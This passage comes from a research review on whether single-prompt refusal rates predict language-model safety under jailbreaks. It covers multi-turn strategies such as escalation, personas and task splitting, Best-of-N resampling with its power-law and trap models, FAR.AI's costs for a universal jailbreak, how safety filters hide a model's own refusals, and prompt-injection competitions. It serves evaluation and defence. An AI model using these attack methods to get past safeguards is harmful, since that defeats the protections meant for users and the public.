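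A correlation of 0.5 is lower than the correlations between HarmBench's attacks but within the range of those between PandaBench's. Conley and Chang are right that a single-prompt rate is not a reliable substitute for a conversation test, but it can help sort models into broad groups. All seven models with single-prompt unsafe rates below 5% had unsafe rates below 25% in conversation, while four of the six with single-prompt rates above 15% had conversation rates above 30%.

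The single-prompt rate is an even weaker predictor of how much a model's rate will change, with a rank correlation of −0.43 for the nine models and about −0.2 for all 15.

Conley and Chang recommend a manual review of any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points. This is an odd safety rule because it would flag Nova 2 Lite, the safest model in conversation, and pass a model that failed 90% of the time in both tests. Their recommendation that developers publish both rates is more useful. Anthropic already discusses single-turn and multi-turn results separately for Claude Opus 5.

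### Models that are weak to every conversational strategy

The attacker in Cisco's conversations used five strategies: escalating gradually, adopting a persona, keeping the purpose ambiguous, splitting the task into innocent-looking parts, and recasting a request after a refusal. Averaged over the models, the unsafe rate ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for personas. Rates varied far more between models, and the gap between the highest and lowest was 79.51 to 89.25 points, depending on the strategy. Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning had high rates under all five.

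Conley and Chang conclude that developers should plan their defences separately for each strategy. The spreads only weakly support this, because they could be just as large if the choice of strategy made no difference.

Cisco's earlier study of open-weight models has the figures needed to check. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, sent 1,024 single prompts to each of eight models and then attacked them in conversation with the same five strategies:

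| Model | Unsafe, single prompts | Unsafe, conversation | Least and most effective strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 89% and 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | 82% and 91% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 82% and 89% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 71% and 87% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 49% and 61% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 46% and 50% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.35% | 39.66% | 36% and 43% |
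| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | 20% and 33% |

The choice of strategy hardly mattered. Differences between models account for 98% of the variation in the 40 rates, compared with 76% across HarmBench's four attacks. The rank correlation between any two strategies is at least 0.88, so using only one would have ranked the models in almost the same order.

Some of this agreement may come from the test itself, because GPT-3.5 Turbo played the attacker in every conversation and also judged the answers. Five strategies used by one attacker are probably more alike than a role-play template and a string of optimised text. Still, the result suggests that resistance to conversational attacks is a fairly general trait of a model, at least against one attacker.

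The single-prompt results predicted the order of the models in conversations somewhat better than they did for the closed models, with a rank correlation of 0.62. Without Gemma 3 1B, the main exception, the correlation is about 0.83. The correlation between the single-prompt rate and the size of the increase is 0.48, whereas it was negative in Cisco's other study, which tested the closed models.

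Chang and colleagues attribute Gemma's small increase to Google's emphasis on safety, and the large increases for Llama and Qwen to developers who put capability first. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the largest increase of the 15 closed models, which is evidence against that explanation. Gemma 3 1B also has only one billion parameters, so it may have been unable to give a useful answer at the end of a long exchange. *SafeMT* (2025), which tested models that accept images, found that Gemma 3 models of every size it tested had the sharpest rise in harmful answers between a single prompt and a two-turn conversation.

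Cisco also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells a product called AI Defense. It uses the 2026 results to argue that protection has to come from outside the model. This is a reason to be careful with its more sweeping conclusions, such as the claim that no current model is safe in conversation. There is less reason to doubt the order of the models, since Cisco has nothing obvious to gain from it.

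### Grok with reasoning on and off

Two of the 15 entries are Grok 4.1 Fast, tested with reasoning off and on. Reasoning means that the model works through a problem in writing before it answers. The conversational attacks succeeded 88.30% of the time with reasoning off and 43.47% of the time with it on.

On single prompts the same setting made a much smaller difference, lowering the unsafe rate from 34.15% to 23.98%. The improvement was larger in conversation not only because conversation started with a higher unsafe rate, since it was also larger in log-odds, at 2.3 compared with 0.5 on single prompts. A tester who used only single prompts would have missed most of the benefit. The unsafe rate rose by 54 points from single prompts to conversation in one mode and by 19 in the other, so the increase depends on a model's settings as well as on the model.

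A second pair of models gives a similar result. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) tested ten models with an automated conversational attack, using 100 harmful requests on each. The attack succeeded on 97% of requests against Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and on 42% against its reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking. This comparison is less controlled than the Grok one because the two Kimi models are separate releases and may also differ in training.

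The attack also sent more messages to some models than to others. It dropped conversations that were going badly, and it sent Kimi K2 Thinking an average of 28 messages per request, compared with 80 for GPT-OSS 20B, on which it succeeded 78% of the time. Some of Kimi K2 Thinking's apparent resistance may be due to conversations being dropped early.

Reasoning does not help against every attack. Young cites an attack that cut refusals from 98% to below 2% by tampering with the model's visible reasoning. He suspects that reasoning lets a model notice a manipulative framing but also gives attackers who target the reasoning itself something extra to exploit. Neither pair is enough to establish whether training a model to reason makes it safer in general.

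### Do independent studies agree?

The order of models seems fairly consistent between testers. Cisco's open-weight study and Young's have two models in common, and DeepSeek V3.1 was less safe than GPT-OSS 20B in both. Young's unsafe rates were much higher, at 99% and 78% compared with Cisco's 80% and 40%. He used a stronger attacker that could run up to six conversations at once for each request. He also used DeepSeek V3.1 as both attacker and main judge. A second judge agreed with it on 79% of a sample and labelled fewer answers harmful, so Young's rates may be somewhat too high.

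Later models from the same developers also fit Cisco's results. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack it tried in July 2026, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to break.

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) provides the closest independent figure for how well safety on single messages predicts safety in conversations. In its benchmark of conversations with Chinese teenagers, models' scores on isolated requests and in continuing conversations had a rank correlation of 0.73. Some models still changed rank considerably, with GLM-4-32B going from sixth place to first and DeepSeek-V2-Lite from third to eighth.

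Most studies find that conversation makes models less safe on average. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical conversations in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the third, and models specialised in medicine fell below 4. In *MultiBreak* (2026), conversations succeeded more often than single-message attacks with the same harmful aims. But *MultiBreak* sorts its conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak needed, which suggests that they had already worked on some model. That would favour them in the comparison.

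Some models besides Nova are also exceptions. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) tested small open-weight models on two sets of requests, one global and one local. On the global set, Phi's unsafe rate rose from 9% in one turn to 35% in several. On the local set, the unsafe rate fell for most models, and Qwen-2 7B's fell from 79% to 9%. Since the same models moved in opposite directions on different requests, the direction of the change can't depend on the model alone.

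It is also unclear how much of the usual increase comes from the conversation itself. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that multi-turn attacks also use better-written prompts, a policy for when to change direction and more tries, any of which may raise the success rate. Young's results show that a model can fail a multi-turn test with little conversation. His attack on Mistral Large 3 succeeded on all 100 requests, and the average successful conversation was one turn long. The attacker needed only 115 messages for the 100 requests, so the model nearly always gave way to the first message. For DeepSeek V3.1 and the standard Kimi K2, the average was 1.6 turns.

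## Repeated attempts and the cost of breaking a model

Mistral Large 3 nearly always complied with Young's first message. Most models take more attempts to break, so the number of attempts allowed matters more for them. The same attack on the same model can succeed on 1% of requests with one try each and on most of them with a hundred tries each.

### Why the average is not enough

Suppose request i draws a harmful answer with probability p_i on each try, and the tries are independent. The model refuses all N tries with probability (1 − p_i)^N. Over K requests, the share that draw at least one harmful answer is therefore:

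unsafe rate after N tries = (1/K) Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^N]

Here are three models that each give a harmful answer 1% of the time on a single try:

| How the 1% is spread over the requests | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has p = 0.01 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| One request in ten has p = 0.1, the rest never work | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| One request in a hundred always works, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

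A test with one try per request can't distinguish these models. If the average success rate on one try is p, the rate after N tries is between p and 1 − (1 − p)^N, and it reaches the upper limit only when every request is equally likely to work. For an average of 1% and 100 tries, the range is 1% to 63%, which is too wide to be much use.

Real systems differ in how their failures are spread across requests. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two defences for the same model. The first stopped 99.8% of single tries, but 12 of 100 requests got through at least once within 100 tries. The second stopped only 95.6% of single tries, yet 10 requests got through. The first defence's failures were about 20 tries scattered over 12 requests, while the second's were about 440 tries concentrated on 10.

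To predict the effect of allowing more attempts, a tester therefore needs the distribution of p_i over the requests, as well as its average. Estimating that distribution requires sending each request several times. If the tester can make 1,000 attempts in total, sending 100 requests ten times each gives some idea of the spread, but a less precise average than sending 1,000 different requests once each.

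The distribution of p_i is also specific to one attack. The p_i for plain requests predict how well repeating those requests will work, but they may not resemble the p_i for the same requests written in verse.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking and its power law

Interest in attacks that use many attempts dates mainly from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* by Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024). Their attack makes small random changes to a request's spelling and sends new versions until one works. They ran it on 159 HarmBench requests, with up to 10,000 versions of each.

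With one plain try per request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one of the 159 requests (0.6%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. After 10,000 altered tries per request, the rates were 78% for Claude and 50% for Gemini. Claude's rate had already reached 41% after the first hundred tries.

Hughes and colleagues also sent the plain requests 500 times without changing them. Altered versions succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as these repeats, depending on the model. On Gemini, 500 altered tries got unsafe answers to 24% of requests, 3.5 times the rate for plain repeats, which implies a rate of about 7% for the repeats. Gemini's baseline unsafe rate was therefore 0% with one try and about 7% with 500, so a baseline also needs to be reported with the number of tries.

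When they plotted the results, the attack success rate followed a simple curve over several orders of magnitude:

−log(attack success rate) = a·N^(−b)

This is a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Hughes and colleagues fitted lines to the first 1,000 tries, and these predicted the text results at 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 points. The slope *b* was similar for many models, but *a* varied a lot. If *b* were the same for every model, their curves would never cross, and a ranking of the models at one number of tries would hold at any other.

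Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a similar curve by assuming that the p_i follow a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken then falls roughly as N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests have a p_i close to zero.

They tested this with three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. From 100 tries per request, their method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 points. Putting each request's observed success rate directly into the formula gave an error of 12.04 points. This cruder method goes wrong because a request that never worked in 100 tries gets a p_i of zero and is predicted never to work, although its true p_i might be one in 500.

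So the distribution of p_i, measured under a given attack, predicts well how that attack will do with more attempts. Which attack works better can still change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random spelling changes worked less often than a trained generator of adversarial text on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

Which of the two models was more vulnerable also depended on the attack. After 1,000 tries, the trained generator had succeeded on 72% to 75% of requests against GPT-4.1-mini, depending on the judge, and 99% to 100% against Llama. An attack that rewrites requests strategically did slightly better against GPT-4.1-mini than against Llama. The generator had learned its attacks on an earlier Llama model, which probably explains its success against Llama.

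### The trap model

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the fixed power law. The paper borrows a model from physics in which a particle sits in a trap and occasionally gets enough energy to jump out. Each request has a barrier E_i, and a try succeeds with probability p_i = e^(−E_i). A barrier of 3 gives a success rate of about 5%, and a barrier of 7 gives about 0.1%. Across requests, the barriers follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (The full version has five parameters, because it separates the part of the barrier that belongs to the request from the part that changes with each alteration.)

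A bell curve has fewer extremely hard requests than Feng and colleagues' beta distribution, so the share of requests still unbroken should fall faster and faster as the number of tries grows, and Biroli found that it did. On Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the exponent, which would stay constant under a power law, rose from 0.33 at 30 tries to 0.89 at 3,000.

The experiments covered five open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. The 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 Instruct received 400 requests from AdvBench, with up to 10,000 altered tries on each. The other three models received only 100 requests, with far fewer tries on each. Most of the alterations added random noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the model, which an outside attacker could not do. But the results of a smaller test with spelling changes fitted the same form.

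Given results with up to 100 alterations, the trap model predicted the unbroken share at up to 10,000 alterations to within a factor of about 1.2 on average. Feng and colleagues' method was off by a factor of about 1.7 for the 3B model and 1.9 for the 7B model.

The first two columns of figures below are Biroli's fitted values. The last two are approximate rates calculated from them with the N-tries formula:

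| Model | Mean barrier μ | Spread σ | Unsafe, 1 try | Unsafe, 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no refusal training | 0.72 | 0.32 | 51% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.75 | 1.89 | 20% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.03 | 0.69 | 6% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 3.07 | 0.55 | 5% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 4.40 | 1.76 | 5% | 63% |

The models' safety ranking changes as the number of attempts grows. Llama is about three times as likely as Gemma to give a harmful answer on the first try, but it is safer after a hundred. The two Qwen Instruct models tie on the first try and end up 34 points apart. These changes come from differences in σ, the spread in how many tries each request needs. When σ is large, some requests succeed almost at once and others fail for thousands of tries, while a small σ means that all requests succeed after about the same number.

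Each value in the table describes a model under one attack at one noise strength. Biroli set that strength separately for each of the five models, aiming for a typical success rate of 1% to 5% per try, so the table does not rank them fairly. With weaker noise, the 3B model's mean barrier rose from about 3 to nearly 7.

The judge's false positives are a bigger problem. In a hand check of 500 of the 3B model's answers, Biroli found that only 14% of those the main judge had flagged were harmful. Of the answers that a second judge also flagged, 88% were harmful.

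Biroli refitted the two Qwen Instruct models under that stricter rule, which changed their ranking on a single try. The 7B model is about ten times worse than the 3B on one try, with attacks succeeding roughly 1.3% of the time compared with 0.14%. After 10,000 tries the two are effectively tied, with 43 of the 400 requests never having worked on the 7B model and 39 never having worked on the 3B. The choice of judge determines which model looks safer on one try, but under either rule the 7B model, which has the wider spread, does relatively better as the number of tries grows.

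When an attacker makes many attempts at each request, the judge's false positives add up along with the real successes. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in a thousand, over 1,000 attempts per request it will flag at least one answer for about 63% of the requests that the model never complied with. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every flagged answer by hand for this reason.

### Rare failures are hard to count

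The p_i are hardest to estimate for the models that refuse most reliably. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, drew up to five answers per request from several small models. Drawing more answers revealed more failures in every model, and most of the increase came by the third answer. But the estimates were unstable when failures were rare. With three answers per request, the Gemma model they tested failed on only four requests, and a count of four is compatible with an expected count from about one to ten. Their judges were also simple rules based on refusal phrases and instruction-like wording, which makes such small counts even less reliable.

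Luo and Gowda recommend about three answers per request as a practical compromise. Three answers can catch common failures with little compute, but they are a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. A request with a p_i of 1% will show no failure in three tries 97% of the time, and it takes about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

### FAR.AI's price for a reliable jailbreak

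An attacker who can pay for more tries will usually make them, so it makes sense to measure the attacker's budget in money. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 on 100 tries per request against GPT-4o and succeeded on half of the requests. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, extended the idea to the price of finding a reusable jailbreak.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The 360 harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. To save money, they tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then ran the promising ones on 24 more and finally on all 72. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75%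 of a domain's requests.

| Model | Plain requests answered | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 360 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 360 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 360 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 of 360 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The dollar figures are good for comparing models but poor as absolute prices. They assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and they depend on how the cost is calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 as the price of breaking Grok on cyberattacks. A second method in the paper, which includes the cost of confirming a jailbreak and gives less weight to near-copies, gives $206. Grok was the cheapest model to break under every setting tested in the paper.

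Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they calculated $14,000 as the least an attacker would probably have to spend if one existed. The bound is the same for both models, so it can't be used to tell which is stronger.

It also applies only to these 67 attack techniques, which were all static, meaning that the attacker never changed course in response to the model's answers. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted Fable 5 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak a month before FAR.AI tested the model. Anthropic restored access on July 1, about two weeks before the test. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports that his team has found universal jailbreaks in every frontier model it has tested, though finding them now takes much more work.

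### Did plain refusals predict the price?

The second column of the table comes from a separate run without a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues sent each plain request ten times and counted it as a safety failure if any answer was harmful, so this baseline is stricter than the usual single try.

Baselines differ far less between models than the price of a jailbreak does. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini each answered one of 360 requests at baseline, but random search found a universal jailbreak for Gemini at $278 and none for Sol. Grok answered 15 (4.2%), which is a real difference, and it was also the easiest model to break. A buyer relying on the baseline would have been right to worry about Grok but would have had no reason to prefer Sol to Gemini.

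Half of the 360 requests state their harmful purpose openly, and the other half are technical questions that leave it unstated. All of the harmful answers behind Grok's higher rate were to the technical questions. None of the four models gave a harmful answer to the openly harmful requests, which are the kind most baseline tests use.

A small attack test was a better predictor. Across the five domains on Gemini and Grok, success rates for the random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. Both sets drew on the same 67 techniques, which favours a high correlation, but the result suggests that a small run of assembled attacks reveals more about a model's weak points than a long run of plain requests.

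### The model's refusals and the filters around it

A commercial model may decline a harmful request because of its refusal training, or a separate filter, usually a smaller model, may block the request before the main model writes anything. Other filters can check the answer as the model produces it. Most tests record both the model's own refusals and blocks by filters as refusals.

Timm and colleagues counted how often each service blocked the plain requests before the model had written anything. For Claude Fable 5 the figure was 100% in every domain. Its perfect baseline is therefore a result for the filter, and the test provides no information about how often the model itself would have refused. The other three services blocked requests much more selectively:

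| Domain | Blocked, GPT-5.6 Sol | Blocked, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Blocked, Grok 4.5 | Plain requests Grok answered | Cost to break Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 1% | 1% | 39% | 0 of 72 | $102 |
| Biological | 90% | 99% | 82% | 1 of 72 | over $14,000 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 11% | 0% | 6% | 7 of 72 | $136 |
| Explosives | 8% | 0% | 0% | 4 of 72 | $164 |
| Cyber | 88% | 0% | 0% | 3 of 72 | $206 |

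Grok's refusals of plain requests did not predict where it was weak under attack. It answered none of the plain chemistry requests, but chemistry was the cheapest domain to break. It answered one plain biology request, and biology was the only domain where the attacks failed. The costs come from the paper's second method.

Biology was also the only domain in which Gemini had no universal jailbreak, and the only one in which both services blocked most plain requests. This strongly suggests that the filters were responsible, but does not prove it, because the judge may have missed some successes. In a check against human labels, it missed 33% of the true jailbreaks in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked every time would have scored about 67%, below the 75% that Timm and colleagues required. Attacks could still meet this threshold, since the expert attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks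 in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

Filters complicate prediction because they recognise plain harmful requests most easily, so a baseline test may measure only the filter. An attacker who disguises a request well enough to pass the filter then faces the model's own refusals, which the baseline did not test. Conversely, removing a filter for testing can make a system look less protected than it is in use. Hughes and colleagues turned off Gemini 1.5 Pro's optional filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same, so their 50% figure describes the model with less protection than some customers had.

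GPT-5.6 Sol's results are harder to explain. Its service blocked at most about a tenth of the plain requests on chemistry, explosives, and radiological and nuclear threats, yet none of the 1,500 attacks was universal on those topics either. Its refusal training may be unusually robust, or a filter on its reasoning or answers may have stopped what the first filter let through. Timm and colleagues' figures cover only blocks before the model starts writing, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

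## Model size and general capability as predictors

A buyer who can't distinguish two models by their refusals, as with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro in FAR.AI's test, might compare their size (usually given as the number of parameters) or their general capability (their scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning). Capability scores are public for most models, but the evidence on whether more capable models are harder to trick is mixed. In one study, the more capable models were less safe.

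### A capability score from twelve tests

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied how many safety tests simply track general capability. Their title, *Safetywashing*, is their word for passing off gains in capability as gains in safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each test to the same mean and spread. A model's capability score is a weighted sum of its 12 rescaled scores, with weights chosen to spread the models as far apart as possible (the first principal component). This score accounts for 71% of the variation in the 12 tests.

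Next they calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and the results of several adversarial tests, with every test scored so that higher means safer or more robust. They did the same for the computing power used to train each model.

| Test | Kind | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Language questions chosen to fool models | 0.82 | 0.86 |
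| AdvGLUE | Altered language questions | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Altered language questions, stronger attacks | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| GCG | Jailbreak, optimised text | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreak, templates | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| TAP | Jailbreak, rewriting by a second model | −0.43 | −0.23 |

Ren and colleagues describe this as a difference between static tests, which more capable models pass more often, and dynamic attacks, where capability doesn't help. The word "dynamic" doesn't fit the jailbreaks very well, because all three came from HarmBench as finished prompts and were as fixed as the questions in ANLI.

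A more likely explanation is that the tests require different things. A model needs ability to answer ANLI questions correctly, but it can pass a jailbreak test without any, by giving no harmful answer. A check by Ren and colleagues supports this. Scores on the unaltered versions of the AdvGLUE questions had a correlation of 0.62 with capability, almost the same as the 0.66 for the altered ones. AdvGLUE therefore mostly measures how good a model was before the attack.

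The negative correlations mean that more capable models tended to be less safe under jailbreaks. With 26 models, only the correlation for TAP is clearly different from zero (a rough 95% interval runs from −0.70 to −0.05). The correlations are probably negative because of the mix of developers, who differ in how much safety training they do. Llama 2 7B had a lot of safety training and has a low capability score of −1.86, while Mixtral 8x22B scores 4.85 and comes from a company whose early models had very little safety training.

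The baseline predicted safety under attack much better in HarmBench. Its rank correlation with safety under the same three kinds of attack was at least 0.77, although the group of models was somewhat different.

### Changing the size and little else

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) compared models of different sizes within the same family to avoid mixing developers. They used ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and the same training data, and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam, and the attacks added a short string of text to the end of the input. They counted only items that a model got right before the attack, because errors on the other items might only show that the model was bad at the task.

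Among models without safety training, size did not reliably predict resistance to attack. On film reviews, the main optimised-text attack fooled the smallest Pythia model nearly every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, one model was easier to fool than a smaller one, despite having more than 50 times as many parameters. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

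The clearest trend came from the Qwen2.5 chat models, which had been through safety training. On harmful requests, each model was more robust than the next smaller one. Howe and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each safety example, and their adversarial training experiments support this. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, though each round took more computing power.

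Larger models were also more robust to changes in the attack. After being trained against attack strings at the end of a message, large models kept most of their robustness when the string was moved to 90% of the way through the message, while small models kept less. No model was robust when the string was moved to the beginning.

But model size may have added little to the baseline as a predictor. The smallest Qwen2.5 chat model handled about 56% of the plain harmful requests safely and the largest about 98%, so a tester could have told them apart without attacking either.

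### The gap between attacker and target

When a second language model writes the jailbreaks, their success depends on its ability as well as the target's. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, varied both. They removed the refusal training from 22 open-weight models and used them to attack 29 targets, testing more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Each attacker used up to four methods, including PAIR and TAP, with up to 25 tries on each of 50 HarmBench requests. Panfilov and colleagues kept the most successful method's result for each pair.

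They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and fitted a straight line for each target:

log-odds(attack success) = k × [log-odds(attacker's score) − log-odds(target's score)] + b

Log-odds here are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a rate or score p. The slope k measures how much the attacker gains from being more capable, and b sets the success rate when the two are equally capable. For a typical target, Panfilov and colleagues give k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. With these values, an attacker that scores 60% on MMLU-Pro would succeed on about 65% of requests against a target that scores 40%. If the scores were reversed, the success rate would be about 10%.

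The shape of this relationship is better established than its level. In the separate fits for individual targets, the median b is 1.23 when the same four outliers are excluded. That would imply a 77% success rate when attacker and target are equally capable, compared with 31% from the typical line.

The formula also helps explain why baselines mislead. Panfilov and colleagues treat a plain request as an attack by the weakest possible attacker, one that scores about 11% on MMLU-Pro by guessing at random. The baseline would determine the whole curve only if the slope k were the same for every target, but k ranges from 0.92 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 2.31 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. With a baseline success rate of 5%, the strongest attacker, which scored 62% on MMLU-Pro, would succeed 36% of the time at the lower slope and 95% of the time at the higher one.

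Panfilov and colleagues report that more capable targets were harder to break, with capability accounting for 83% of the variation in a curved fit. They cite Ren and colleagues for the same trend, but Ren and colleagues' tables show the opposite. Higher scores in those tables mean safer models, so the negative correlations indicate that more capable models tended to be less safe.

The 83% leaves out four early Llama models that were far more robust than their capability would suggest. It also depends heavily on closed models. Among the 22 open-weight targets, the rank correlation between a target's capability and the strongest attacker's expected success rate, calculated from the fitted curves, is 0.09, or −0.18 without the four Llamas. So capability hardly predicted which open-weight models were safer against a strong attacker. The steep fall in attack success comes from closed reasoning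 models, which were more capable than any attacker. They may also have had more safety training, so capability is not necessarily the cause.

To test the formula on new models, Panfilov and colleagues compared each family's curve with results for closed models from Google and OpenAI. The Qwen2.5 curve fitted closely, but nobody could have known beforehand to use it, and the Llama 3 curve predicts safer models than the Qwen2.5 curve does. Every closed model was also stronger than every attacker, so the test covered only one end of the curve. Even lines fitted directly to the closed models explain only 29% of the variation in attack success rates for o3 and 31% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with about 80% for most Qwen2.5 models.

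Panfilov and colleagues also used the typical line to forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them in capability. The forecast assumes that MMLU-Pro fairly measures a person's skill at jailbreaking, and that people attack in much the same way as these four methods.

### Frontier models against human attackers

Two large public competitions provide evidence about human attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, which the security company Gray Swan AI ran with the UK AI Security Institute. Nearly 2,000 people tried 1.8 million times to get 22 AI agents (models that can use tools such as email or a database) to break their rules. Many of the attacks were prompt injections, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

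The organisers then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models and compared the results with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. More capable models tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, but there were many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust. Longer reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little more robust and hardly helped o3-mini.

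In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, GPQA scores accounted for 9.7% of the variation in robustness. That is a correlation of about 0.31, and Davies confirms that the more capable models were slightly safer. If the comparison covers about 20 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.66. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as a summary of two years of testing, but this comparison uses attacks from the same competition, so it isn't independent evidence.

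The institute concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on the effort its developer puts into them. Its testers needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. The newer model was probably also more capable, so that comparison alone doesn't rule out capability as the explanation. A better comparison is within a single model, which took about five hours to break on biological misuse and 10 minutes on another harmful subject, a difference that general capability can't explain.

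Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a second competition, with 464 participants, 13 models and about 272,000 attempts. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the more capable models. The correlation between capability and robustness was again weak. Most of the models ran with reasoning turned off, so they may have been less capable than their published scores suggest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026.

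Prompt injection tests a somewhat different skill from refusing a harmful request, because the agent has to tell its user's instructions from an outsider's, so the competitions are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. Neither competition included plain harmful requests as a baseline.

### Safety through incapacity

These studies disagree about the direction of the effect partly because capability both helps and hinders the attacker. To give a harmful answer under attack, a model has to understand the altered request, agree to help, and know enough to do so. A more capable model understands altered requests better and knows more, which makes it more dangerous, but it may also be better at recognising the harm and refusing.

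Suppose three models receive harmful requests in a cipher, and each knows enough to answer any request it can decode:

| Model | Requests decoded | Harmful answers to decoded requests | Attacked unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Medium | 70% | 50% | 35% |
| Large | 100% | 10% | 10% |

The small model has the lowest attacked unsafe rate, although it is by far the least likely to refuse. The rate rises from the small model to the medium one and falls again for the large one, so comparing only two of the sizes could suggest that larger models are either less safe or safer. The Qwen2.5 models in PandaBench had a similar peak in the middle of the size range. Panfilov and colleagues cite another study, which found that capable models refuse more consistently and weak ones often fail to produce anything harmful.

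Attacks that are hard to follow, such as encodings and long sets of instructions, tend to work less well on small models, as the Base64 and JailMeter results showed. Howe and colleagues note that attacks which fill a long message with examples of bad behaviour often work better on larger models, which can take in more text. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a capable model may understand a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't read, so upgrading only the main model can make the whole system easier to attack.

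Small models get less of this protection against attacks in ordinary language, because nearly every model can read them. A large model's better judgement has more chance to help against these attacks. In Panfilov and colleagues' study, the most capable targets resisted persuasion and role-play better, at least when the attacker was weaker than they were. Verse falls somewhere between ordinary language and text that small models struggle to read, which may be why the smallest GPT-5 model resisted it best while the larger model did better in several other families. For optimised text, Howe and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of size depends on whether the model has had safety training.

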